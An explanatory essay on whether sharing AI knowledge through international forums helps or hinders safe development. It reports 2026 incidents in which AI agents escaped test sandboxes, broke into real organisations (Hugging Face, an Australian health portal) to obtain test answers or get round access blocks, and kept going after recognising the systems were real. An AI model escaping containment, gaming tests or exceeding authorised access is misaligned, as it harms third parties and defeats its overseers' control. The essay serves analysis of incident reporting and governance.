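# Does sharing AI knowledge across borders through international forums help or hinder safe development?

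## What is shared, and through which forums?

AI knowledge sharing means passing AI research, models, test methods, incident reports or practical know-how to people in another country. Researchers and companies do most of it, through papers, products and moves between employers. Governments also share knowledge through forums, which are standing bodies or recurring meetings where governments exchange information or agree on texts. One of these, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), produced the first intergovernmental standard on AI in May 2019. The newest forum is a dialogue that the United States and China announced in September 2026. Those two countries carry unusual weight because their companies build almost all of the leading general-purpose models, according to UN scientists cited in The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*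 (2026).

Supporters of sharing argue that it makes AI safer for everyone because governments can use each other's test methods, a warning about a failure in one laboratory can prevent the same failure elsewhere, and rivals who can see what the other side is doing have less reason to rush. The UN's scientific panel leaned this way in its preliminary report of July 2026, which called for stronger independent evaluation, international cooperation and common standards, according to Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*.

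Opponents argue that sharing is either harmful or useless. Knowledge that helps a foreign laboratory test a model may also help it build a stronger one, and a careful developer that gives up its lead loses time it could have used for safety work. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called American laboratories' technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, November 2026). Bessent also helped set up the dialogue with China, so one person can hold much of both positions. Other critics worry less about leaks and more that forums will produce statements nobody has to act on.

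### What counts as safe development

Safe development means fewer accidents, less misuse and less pressure to cut corners. An accident is unintended harm, as when an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) breaks into a site its developer never meant it to touch. Misuse is when a user deliberately causes harm, for example by building a biological weapon with a model's help. The pressure to cut corners comes from competition, since a company or state that fears a rival will overtake it may shorten or skip its tests.

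One act of sharing can make accidents less likely and misuse more likely, so there may be no single answer to whether it helps. If a government lets a foreign laboratory study a strong model closely, the laboratory might find a flaw that would have caused accidents, but also learn how to make the model write malware.

The definition also leaves out much of what forums do. When ministers of the G20, a group of large economies, met in North Carolina in September, most of their joint statement concerned public services, workers' skills, intellectual property and supply chains (G20, 2026). A forum can achieve aims like these without affecting safety.

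### From principles to know-how

Countries can share anything from texts that governments want everyone to read to skills that companies guard closely. Policy principles are harmless to share because they state what governments want from AI without explaining how to build or test it. The standard example is the OECD's AI Principles, which call for innovative and trustworthy AI that respects human rights and democratic values. OECD's *Evolving with innovation* counts 47 jurisdictions that endorse them, including the European Union.

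Forums also share risk reports, such as the UN panel's preliminary report, for which 40 scientists from 37 countries reviewed existing research on AI's abilities and harms. According to co-chair Maria Ressa, the report includes only findings with broad scientific consensus. One finding is that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent. Because the panel works from existing research, the report discloses little new information. It is useful because scientists from many countries agreed on one account.

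An incident report is an account of a harmful or unexpected event involving an AI system, sent to others so that they can act on it. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* describes how OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, acknowledged in 2026 that its autonomous agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Other developers could use the details to check their own agents, and the affected government would want to know that no one had ordered the intrusion. But a useful report probably explains how the break-in worked, and it embarrasses the company that writes it.

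Governments have begun to write joint guidance on how to run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from an international network of government institutes that test advanced AI, sets out the steps in order. The evaluator decides why the test is needed, defines precisely what it should measure, picks suitable existing benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks), settles how to ask the questions and score the answers, then runs the test and looks for bugs. Small conventions, such as reporting confidence intervals, matter when institutes compare results. If one institute reports that a model got 83 of 100 questions right and another reports 87 for a rival model, there may be no real difference between the models, because the 95 per cent confidence interval around 83 runs from 74 to 89.

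The guide mostly covers less sensitive parts of the field. It leaves out red-team testing, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, as well as tests of AI agents and studies of whether a model gives people real help with a dangerous task. But one chapter deals with capability elicitation, which means drawing out the most a trained model can do so that testers don't underrate it. Someone who does this well can also get more out of the model for other purposes, so this knowledge is dual-use, meaning it serves both beneficial and harmful ends.

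*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from the Canadian AI Safety Institute on the website of Canada's industry ministry (ISED), proposes sorting evaluation knowledge by audience. The public should get enough to understand and trust a result. Trusted bodies, such as governments and the network's institutes, may get more sensitive material under controls. A model's developer may need everything, including the vulnerabilities. The institute would not release to the general public test sets that contain dangerous content (such as question-and-answer pairs on making weapons), methods for defeating a model's safeguards, or a large share of ordinary test questions. It would hold back the ordinary questions because a test stops working when developers train on them.

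Safety techniques make a model less likely to cause harm. In one well-known technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version in 2017. Developers now use it to teach models to refuse dangerous requests, but it also made chatbots far more useful and therefore far more commercially valuable, so a safety technique can be dual-use too.

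Capability research, by contrast, aims to make models more powerful. The clearest example is the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's large language models, which Google researchers described in an open paper in 2017. Any laboratory could copy it, and many did. Companies have since become much more reluctant to publish their best methods.

Access to a model lets outsiders question it without holding a copy. The American and British institutes used such access in 2024 to jointly test a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The developer can watch what testers do and end their access, so granting access is much safer than sharing the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Whoever holds the weights can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards, and no one can take the weights back. Some companies release weights on purpose,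 as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with its R1 model in January 2025. Models that anyone can download like this are called open-weight.

Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to write down and passes mainly by working together, such as the judgement of an engineer who has kept a training run going on a thousand chips. In 2022 Meta made a rare attempt to write some of it down when it published the logbook its engineers had kept while training a model called OPT-175B, including hardware failures and restarts. Whether tacit knowledge is more sensitive than weights is debatable. Sharing weights gives the recipient one finished model, which soon becomes outdated, while sharing know-how lets them build the next one. But know-how takes longer to pass on and is useless without the chips.

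The rest of the argument often relies on a coarser split between safety knowledge, which makes AI systems less likely to cause harm, and capability knowledge, which makes them more powerful. Most of the dispute concerns techniques such as elicitation and human feedback, which belong to both categories.

### What would spread anyway

The fair way to judge a forum is to compare the world with it to the world without it, because the knowledge shared there might have spread anyway. Papers are available abroad the day they appear, anyone can download an open-weight model, companies sell their products and open offices abroad, and researchers take their tacit knowledge with them when they change employers and countries.

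Sharing often only speeds up the spread of knowledge that would have crossed borders anyway. Suppose a training method would reach a foreign laboratory through papers in eighteen months, and an exchange programme delivers it in twelve. Supporters and critics of the programme should then debate the effect of those six months. If the method was already public, the programme saved no time. A government that sends a foreign institute the weights of a model weaker than one already free to download gives away very little.

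The benefits of sharing are also smaller when the material is already public. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, had already released a draft guide to automated benchmark tests for public comment, and the network's guide builds on it. The network added more specific advice for independent evaluators and the agreement of ten governments to a common way of working. That agreement is useful because it makes results from different countries easier to compare, but it is a smaller contribution than a new method would be.

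Forums plausibly make the biggest difference when knowledge would not spread well by other means. Companies have reasons to keep quiet about incidents, and a government that finds a dangerous ability in a model will not publish the details, so without a trusted channel this knowledge may not be shared at all. The UN panel warned that many countries lack the capacity to evaluate the most advanced systems independently. These countries may be unable to use even a published method until someone teaches it to them.

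Two points complicate the comparison. Developers need computing power as well as knowledge, and the panel's figures suggest that most countries have too little to train a frontier model (one at or near the highest capability available at the time), even if they knew exactly how. Fears about spreading capability therefore apply mostly to the United States, China and a few others, although misusing a finished model takes far less computing power. Forums can also slow the spread of knowledge as well as speed it up. The Canadian guide on what evaluators should withhold is itself shared knowledge, but evaluators who follow it will disclose less.

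### The forums

The OECD has 38 member countries. Its recommendations are not legally binding, but the law firm DAC Beachcroft notes that they represent a political commitment that members expect one another to honour. The OECD has AI Principles and also collects companies' own accounts of how they manage AI risks.

That collection of company accounts began with the Group of Seven, or G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the European Union taking part). The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process under Japan's presidency in 2023 and wrote a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Companies report on their practices voluntarily, and more than 50 have pledged to fill in the OECD's revised form, according to the South African news site IT-Online. In *AI Standards for Global Impact*, the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, put the number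 of governments in a wider Friends Group at 56.

The G20 has nineteen member countries, including the United States and China, plus the European Union and the African Union. Its leaders welcomed a set of AI principles in Osaka in 2019, with content taken from the OECD, as the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records. The ministers' 2026 text leaves each member to make its own policy, and where it mentions sharing knowledge about workers' skills, it describes the sharing as "voluntary".

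The network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, has ten members. They founded it in November 2024. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they dropped "safety" from its name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government announced these changes in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members exchange test methods and tools and publish non-binding guidance. Their next guidance should give particular attention to AI agents, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute.

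The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI differs from the other forums because its members are scientists who serve in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their governments. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the panel has 40 members serving three-year terms, with no more than two sharing a nationality or employer. They write one summary report a year, which informs policy without prescribing it and does not cover military AI. Governments discuss the report at a separate yearly meeting of up to two days, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

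China and the United States agreed at a summit in May 2026 to hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). In September they set up the dialogue and a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official announcements, which match closely except that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". Ahead of the leaders' November meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

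| Forum | Members | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | 38 countries, without China; 47 jurisdictions endorse its AI Principles | Policy principles, companies' reports on their practices |
| Hiroshima AI Process | The G7 and the EU, with a wider Friends Group of 56 governments | A code of conduct, company reports through the OECD |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Policy principles, experience with adoption and skills |
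| Network of AI safety institutes | Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US | Evaluation methods and tools, some joint tests |
| UN scientific panel | 40 scientists in a personal capacity | A yearly risk report for all 193 UN member states |
| US-China dialogue | The two governments | Views on risks; testing practices and incident notices are planned |

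None of these forums can compel a member to share anything. China is not in the network, where the most technical exchange takes place. It meets the United States only in the G20, at the UN and in the new dialogue, and what is exchanged there has so far been mostly principles, reports and plans.

None of these forums has a programme for sharing model weights or the secrets of frontier training. The General Assembly came about as close as any when it listed the development of open AI models as a topic for the Global Dialogue. The G20's ministers, by contrast, objected to technology transfer that is not voluntary. If forums do spread capability, they probably do it through dual-use test methods, training programmes for countries that lack expertise, and contacts made at meetings.

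## How can sharing make AI development safer?

Supporters of sharing hope it will spread warnings and test methods. They also argue that the world gets too little safety knowledge unless laboratories and governments pool it, that common tests give developers less reason to move to countries with lax rules, and that regular contact builds the trust needed for harder agreements. The argument about warnings has the most evidence, because AI agents broke into several outside systems in 2026 and the companies' statements show fairly precisely who warned whom, and when.

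### Safety knowledge as a public good

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and whose benefits are hard to limit to the people who paid for it. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust to manage AI training data, treats the safety of AI systems as a public good because any number of people can benefit from it. For example, a safeguard that stops a model from helping someone make a nerve agent also protects people who have never used the model.

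Suppose a method for catching agents that leave their test environment costs $10 million to develop and would save each of five laboratories $4 million in accidents. Together they would save $20 million, but no laboratory will develop it alone, because it would spend $10 million to save $4 million. Laboratories acting alone therefore don't develop methods that cost more than any one of them would save, even when the group as a whole would save more than the cost.

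The five could split the bill at $2 million each, but then each would do better to drop out and copy the result. If two dropped out, the remaining three would pay about $3.3 million each and still come out ahead. If a third left, the deal would collapse, because the last two would pay $5 million each for a benefit of $4 million. Governments face the same temptation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, lists free-riding on others' safety investments among the obstacles to cooperation, along with the difficulty of making believable promises.

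Free-riding is a weaker objection to sharing than it first seems, though. When a small country runs a test that Britain paid for, nobody loses anything unless Britain stops paying because others won't contribute. Sharing gets existing knowledge used, but it doesn't fund new knowledge, and a laboratory that has to give its results away may have less reason to produce them. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) warns that a joint international research project might discourage leading laboratories from doing their own safety research and might also spread dual-use technology. It recommends giving those laboratories' researchers joint posts in the project, restricting membership and securing the information.

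*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes that countries share the funding of safety research as well as its results. Its "Safety Project" would give researchers large amounts of computing power and access to advanced models, and would publish what they learned about safety. Member states could jointly own other inventions with commercial value or license them cheaply, which would give countries a reason to join and pay.

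Companies leave more safety work undone when safety has less effect on what consumers buy, and *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* acknowledges that its free-riding argument depends on the size of this effect. A company has its own reasons to fix a chatbot that insults users, but much less reason to fix a fault that harms strangers. Shared work probably adds most on faults that harm strangers, even though a safer product may invite more use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a meeting of scientists from several countries, identifies certain verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations as areas where even competitors gain by cooperating.

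### Learning from someone else's accident

An incident report can prevent an accident only if someone notices the first failure and tells others. Those others must then recognize that they are exposed too and act in time.

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said its own agents were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking skills in a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from the internet, with some safety filters switched off. The agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

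Anthropic, a direct competitor, responded by searching its own records. It began on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Among 141,006 test runs, it found six in which its Claude models had reached the open internet and broken into real organisations. On 27 July it told the three organisations and Irregular, the Israeli company that had supplied the test environment. On 29 July Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had done something similar in Irregular's tests, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August. OpenAI therefore received a warning about a separate failure eight days after publishing its own report.

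Anthropic names OpenAI's disclosure as the reason for its search, which is good evidence that a laboratory can use a rival's report. But this is a single case, and it doesn't show how often laboratories ignore each other's reports. The break-in at Hugging Face was also front-page news, and a less newsworthy report might not have prompted anyone to act.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces most of the later discoveries to a single scenario, in which engineers had given a fictional target company a name that happened to match a real domain. The test environment was also connected to the internet by mistake, so some models attacked the real company. In Anthropic's four runs of this scenario, the model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It continued even after recognising in its written reasoning that the system was real.

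| Event | When it happened | When the developer learned of it | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models enter three organisations | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Google's Gemini enters three companies | May | Late July at the latest | 18 September |
| OpenAI agent opens files on Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | 23 September |
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face | July | By 21 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face |
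| Meta model enters one company | Date not public | From Irregular | 5 August |
| OpenAI model enters one website in Irregular's test | Date not public | 29 July | 4 August |
| Models go out of bounds in British government tests | From 25 July | 3 August (OpenAI) | By 4 August |

Meta's entry comes from a statement it gave to CBS News, reported in *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. Google spoke only after the Wall Street Journal had the story. Irregular says it told every affected developer in late July, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, so Google kept quiet in public for about seven weeks, though it had made sure that the three hacked companies knew. Google said it had no need to announce the matter because its safety checks had worked as intended and the model had stopped by itself, according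 to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

In the meantime, outsiders couldn't count the cases. *Irregular Won't Reveal If More AI Labs Were Hit* (Mercer, 2026) reported on 7 August that Irregular would not tell Mercer whether the fault had affected other laboratories. *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (OECD, 2026), a 10 August entry in the organisation's incident monitor, covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but not Google, because Google's case wasn't yet public.

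News of the Australian case took longest to reach the victim. The agent was researching public medical spending when it got round the blocks on a government statistics portal, opened some files that weren't public and wrote data to others. OpenAI found this on 11 August while reviewing earlier evaluation work, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026). OpenAI told the government on 10 September through a public mailbox meant for researchers who find software flaws, which further delayed the news reaching ministers. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese confirmed the September date and criticised the delay. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that its models had accessed patient records.

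### What earlier warnings might have prevented

What follows is inference, since nobody can rerun the summer with faster warnings.

The biggest missed chance was probably in the spring. Anthropic's earliest case dates from April and Google's from May. If the April case involved the faulty scenario (Anthropic doesn't date each incident) and somebody had spotted it at once, Irregular could have withdrawn the scenario before Gemini ran it. That might have prevented the OpenAI and Meta cases too. But the companies weren't hiding anything in April. Nobody had noticed the problem, including the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach. Irregular estimates that such incidents occur in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run. Better reporting rules wouldn't have helped at that stage, but better monitoring would have, as would an earlier scare that made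 somebody look.

Faster sharing might have helped in late July. Anthropic identified its three cases on 24 July and published them on 30 July. On 25 July, Britain's AI Security Institute started a cyber evaluation with live internet access, and models from two laboratories went beyond what it had authorised. One of OpenAI's models, for example, used a login token that another laboratory's agent had left in public view. The institute thinks one possible cause was that nobody had told the agents what they could and couldn't do online. A call from Anthropic on 24 July could have prompted the institute to give them those instructions. But OpenAI's public report was already three days old by then and the evaluation still went ahead, so another warning might have changed nothing.

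A public warning from Google would probably have prevented few accidents, because Irregular had already fixed its scenario and each customer had been warned privately. This suggests that the warnings that prevent the most accidents don't always have to be public. The Medicare break-in is harder to connect to the others, because the agent was looking up answers and had no instruction to hack anything. Faster notice couldn't have stopped the intrusion, which OpenAI discovered eight weeks after it happened, but it would have given Australia an extra month to check three other government systems that the agents may also have affected.

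Some lessons also transfer between laboratories better than others, and questions probably transfer better than fixes. OpenAI's agents broke out through an unknown flaw, while Anthropic's used a connection that someone had left open, so a patch for the first problem would not have fixed the second. Anthropic did borrow a question from OpenAI's report, asking whether its own models had reached the internet during tests. Irregular found that even standard security monitoring suits these tests badly, since it flags most of the hacking that the model is supposed to do.

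### Why companies and governments hold back

Reporting can hurt the company that does it. After OpenAI's notice, Australia set up a task force to examine, among other things, whether the company is criminally liable. A cautious lawyer at another company might conclude that silence is safer, although much of Albanese's anger was about the delay. Arnold and Llerena point to a similar unfairness in voluntary systems, where companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. Fortune (2026) reported that executives at other AI companies were demanding more details within days of OpenAI's first statement.

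The law often doesn't require developers to report an AI safety incident. California, New York and Illinois require developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents", which all three states define identically. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the four categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth requires that a model deceived its developer, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company can hardly know all this before it investigates, yet the report is supposed to start the investigation. Californian officials later said that the Hugging Face break-in fell below the threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation.

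Even willing companies struggle to share the useful details. Anthropic held back most of its transcripts to protect the organisations its models had entered. One critic of Irregular's account complained to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". Irregular wants laboratories to agree in advance on a framework for exchanging transcripts.

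To make reporting less burdensome, Arnold and Llerena suggest a short notice first and a full report later, legal protection for confidential material, and letting companies report anonymously and in aggregate. They also note that the EU's AI Act allows European authorities to pass information to other countries that sign confidentiality agreements. On 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents, modelled on aviation, where airlines and regulators study near misses as well as crashes. Participants would first agree on categories of incident and on what to share, according to CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot*.

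Wong was speaking at a follow-up to a September declaration in which more than 20 leaders called for shared reporting of serious incidents. The United States and China didn't sign it (The Independent Singapore, *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*). All four companies behind the 2026 break-ins are American, so for now the pilot would depend on their goodwill or on Washington passing reports along. Washington is at least starting to collect reports. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model practising on a copy of a US visa form had filed 20 incomplete applications on the real State Department site. The White House then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put an official in charge of designing the process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

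A reporting scheme that covers only the big developers would still miss many incidents. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a University of Toronto demonstration that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If somebody released such a worm, the model's developer might not know about it and so might not report it.

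### Common tests

Shared test methods could reduce developers' incentive to launch from countries with weaker safety rules. Suppose one country requires three months of safety tests before release and its neighbour requires none. A developer in a hurry has a reason to launch from the neighbour, and the strict country comes under pressure to relax its rules. If both require the same tests and accept each other's results, the developer saves no time by moving and can release in both countries after one round of testing.

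That only works where governments require the tests, and the international network's guidance is non-binding. The September declaration did ask for mandatory testing before release, but a developer based in a country that hasn't signed has no need to move. The argument therefore probably matters more for the next group of AI-producing countries than for the leading American and Chinese companies.

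A more immediate benefit of sharing would be comparable test results, which the 2026 evaluations show are still far off. The British institute deliberately gave its agents internet access. Anthropic told its model that it had no internet access when it did, and thinks a more accurate prompt might have changed how the model behaved. Two laboratories could run the same hacking exercise under these different conditions and get scores that mean quite different things. A common method would have to settle roughly what OpenAI plans to cover in its own reviews: the scope of the test, internet access, how far to lower safeguards, how to monitor the run and when to stop it. A December 2024 workshop, whose conclusions the Center for Data Innovation published, called for tests of open-source models that even countries with strained relations could trust, which would be harder still.

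Sharing can also spread mistakes, as the Irregular case shows. Four competing companies used the same supplier, so one badly chosen name caused break-ins at all four. A test method that ten governments adopt could spread a blind spot in the same way. Using a common supplier also meant that one repair fixed the scenario for everybody, but the risk of shared blind spots is a reason to keep a few independent tests alongside the common ones.

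### Trust

The last argument is that sharing can build trust gradually. Countries start by exchanging things that would do little damage if they leaked, such as definitions or accounts of incidents that are already public. Each side learns whether the other keeps confidences and whether its reports are true. If both sides prove reliable, the next exchange can be more sensitive. Wong described his pilot as a way to "build confidence before considering a wider framework". Specialists who spoke to VOA, the US-funded broadcaster, see the US-China incident channel in much the same way.

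The summer's incidents give this some support. Warnings took only days where two organisations already worked together. Irregular heard from Anthropic three days after Anthropic's discovery and warned OpenAI two days later. Another warning reached OpenAI six days after the British institute's first alarm. OpenAI's warning to Australia took thirty days. But contact alone didn't produce that warning. On 1 September, three weeks after OpenAI had learned of the Medicare break-in, its chief executive Sam Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister and didn't mention it. A testing contract was more useful than personal access at the highest level, perhaps because it made clear whom to call and gave both sides a reason to.

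Competition law also complicates regular contact between companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that coordinating the pace of development could breach antitrust rules unless the government grants a narrow waiver, and four of the companies have already been sued over an alleged agreement to slow improvement. The White House Accord that six companies signed in September commits them to meet regularly on safety standards, and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* suggests that this clause might serve as the waiver.

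Elections are the bigger threat to cooperation between governments. *The AI Risk Spectrum* points out that safety cooperation needs years or decades of commitment, while new leaders often put competitiveness first and abandon what their predecessors negotiated. Modest arrangements, such as a common incident form or an up-to-date contact list, are probably the least likely to be dropped, since a new government would gain almost nothing by cancelling them.

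## When does sharing spread dangerous capabilities?

Critics fear that shared knowledge will reach criminals and rival armed forces, or that sharing it will make careful developers lose their lead. These fears are better founded for some kinds of sharing than for others, depending in large part on whether the recipients could have got the knowledge elsewhere and whether anyone can defend against its misuse.

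### Safety work that makes models stronger

Some safety techniques also make AI more capable. Training on human feedback, for example, made chatbots more useful as well as safer. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American policy research organisation RAND, gives two more examples. A test of how well a model can hack into computers can also be used to train a model to hack. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, has in a few cases led to more efficient model designs. Those designs are no safer, but they need less computing power, which helps Chinese developers who can't buy the best chips because of US export controls.

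A technique that only makes models more reliable could still increase the total danger. An army has little use for a system that behaves unpredictably, but if the system becomes more reliable, the army may put it into weapons before it is reliable enough. RAND compares this to seatbelts and brakes that encourage people to drive faster.

RAND accepts that China has very good AI researchers who would discover most of these methods anyway, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter if progress at the top laboratories speeds up. It advises talking to China mostly about non-technical matters such as incident reporting, where there is less to leak.

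### Who gains when a finding becomes public?

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that publishing a dangerous finding helps both people who want to cause harm and people who want to prevent it. On safety grounds, publication is only worthwhile if it gives more help to those trying to prevent harm.

Whether sharing spreads a dangerous capability depends partly on who would have learned of it anyway. If nine out of ten criminal groups already use a trick and no bank has heard of it, publishing it informs one more group and every bank. If nobody knows it, publishing it might give it to all ten groups. It also matters who can apply the knowledge, since a finding that requires a large laboratory is of little use to a lone criminal. Finally, it matters whether defenders have a fix that works and reaches the people at risk.

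Disclosing software bugs usually does well by these standards. A researcher who finds a bug typically tells the software's maker first, gives it a few months to fix the bug, and then publishes. The maker can send one patch to millions of computers, and the prospect of publication gives it a reason to hurry. Attackers might well have found the bug on their own. Shevlane and Dafoe agree that disclosure often favours defence in computer security, but they warn that AI researchers had borrowed this conclusion without checking that it fits their own field.

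Sharing AI research may spread dangerous capabilities when AI can exploit weaknesses in people and institutions, which can't be patched the way software can. Suppose a researcher publishes a better way to clone voices. Fraudsters can start using it within days to phone parents and pretend to be their children. Banks can add checks and families can agree on passwords, but that takes years and many people will never do it. A method for designing a dangerous virus would be worse, because a vaccine takes a long time to develop and has to reach billions of people.

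Other AI flaws are more like software bugs. If someone discovers a phrase that makes a chatbot ignore its safety rules, a company that runs the model on its own computers can block the phrase for every user the same day. But if the company has released the weights, it can't change the copies people have already downloaded. Sharing the finding might therefore help defenders when the model is closed and attackers when it is open-weight.

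Unlike publication, a forum allows members to share a finding with a few defenders and nobody else. Irregular's private warnings to its customers in July 2026 were similarly limited. But this is harder with governments, which are often both defenders and attackers. A government's safety institute may want to fix a flaw in a model while its intelligence service wants to use the flaw against another country. Keeping the finding from criminals doesn't solve this problem, which is especially serious between the United States and China.

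### The bird flu papers

Biologists had a similar argument in 2011 and 2012 over H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it didn't spread between humans. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered it so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. They sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

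The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice, and in December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments (*Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*). The board had no legal power to enforce this (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). The journals agreed in principle, if the government created a mechanism to go with the cuts (Scientific American, *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*). In January, 39 flu researchers also agreed to pause this type of experiment for 60 days, and the pause lasted a year.

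In March 2012 the board changed its mind after seeing revised papers, new data and a classified security briefing. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some clarifications. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority thought that the altered viruses didn't appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, so the papers gave little immediate help to anyone planning an attack. They also thought that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for them in the wild, and that censorship might damage the international cooperation that flu surveillance depends on.

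The minority thought Fouchier's virus was probably just as lethal as the original and that his paper would enable misuse in the near term. They also doubted that defenders could use the information, because existing surveillance couldn't spot a highly transmissible flu virus before it spread. Many arguments for sharing, including in AI, have the same weakness, because a finding's usefulness to a good monitoring system doesn't justify sharing it if nobody has built one.

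Michael Osterholm, one of the six who voted against, accused officials of choosing an agenda and speakers that would produce the reversal. The US National Institutes of Health denied this (CIDRAP News' *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012)). The Dutch government delayed Fouchier's paper under export-control law, then gave him a permit. Both papers had been published in full by June 2012.

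The precedent ended in publication, but I don't think it clearly favors openness. A third of the board still objected, and even the majority said that a recipe for a virus both lethal and airborne should not be published. Both sides also agreed that the world needed a secure way to share sensitive findings only with people who had a legitimate need for them. Without one, the board had to choose between releasing the findings to everyone and withholding them entirely.

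A US framework of 2013 then set a sensible test, under which the government would fund this kind of work only if nature could plausibly produce the same virus. Otherwise, Epstein explains, the research itself would be the most likely source of the disease. Applying this test to AI would mean sharing news of a dangerous ability more readily when other developers are about to reach it anyway. But the US rules apply only to government-funded research, and private companies fund most frontier AI.

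### Openness and the room to pause

Publishing can also do harm without an attacker, by narrowing the gap between competitors. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom argues that openness is mostly good in the short run but much more doubtful in the long run.

In the short run, sharing code and ideas freely lets more people use existing AI at almost no extra cost. Bostrom expects the economic benefits to outweigh harms such as military use, though he would make exceptions for things like code for autonomous weapons. The effect on research over a few years is less clear. Companies may invest less if competitors can copy their ideas for free, but they also have selfish reasons to publish, since good researchers like to work where they can build a reputation.

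In the long run, he worries about the last stage before very advanced AI. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, so more developers will be close to the front. Suppose making a finished system safe takes another six months. A developer with a one-year lead can do the work and still be first, but a developer with a two-month lead can't. The same problem arises if a safe system runs much more slowly than an unsafe one. Having more developers near the front also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

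Bostrom also points out that general openness may speed up safety work less than other work, because safety researchers already publish most of what they do.

There are also arguments for openness. Developers fool themselves more easily about whether a system is safe than about whether it works, so outside criticism probably helps safety more than performance. Openness also makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of AI for itself, and a developer who expects to share in a rival's success has less reason to rush. And if advanced AI is still far off, whatever developers publish today would have spread by then anyway. This last argument is less reassuring now than it was in 2017, because the leading models can break into real companies' computer systems.

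Bostrom thinks openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good", provided it doesn't spill over into other kinds of openness. Many supporters of forums would agree. But RAND's examples show that it sometimes does spill over, so most of the disagreement is about how often this happens and how much leaks. This is an empirical question that Bostrom's 2017 essay can't answer, though the evidence from China's armed forces helps a little.

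### Llama and the Chinese military

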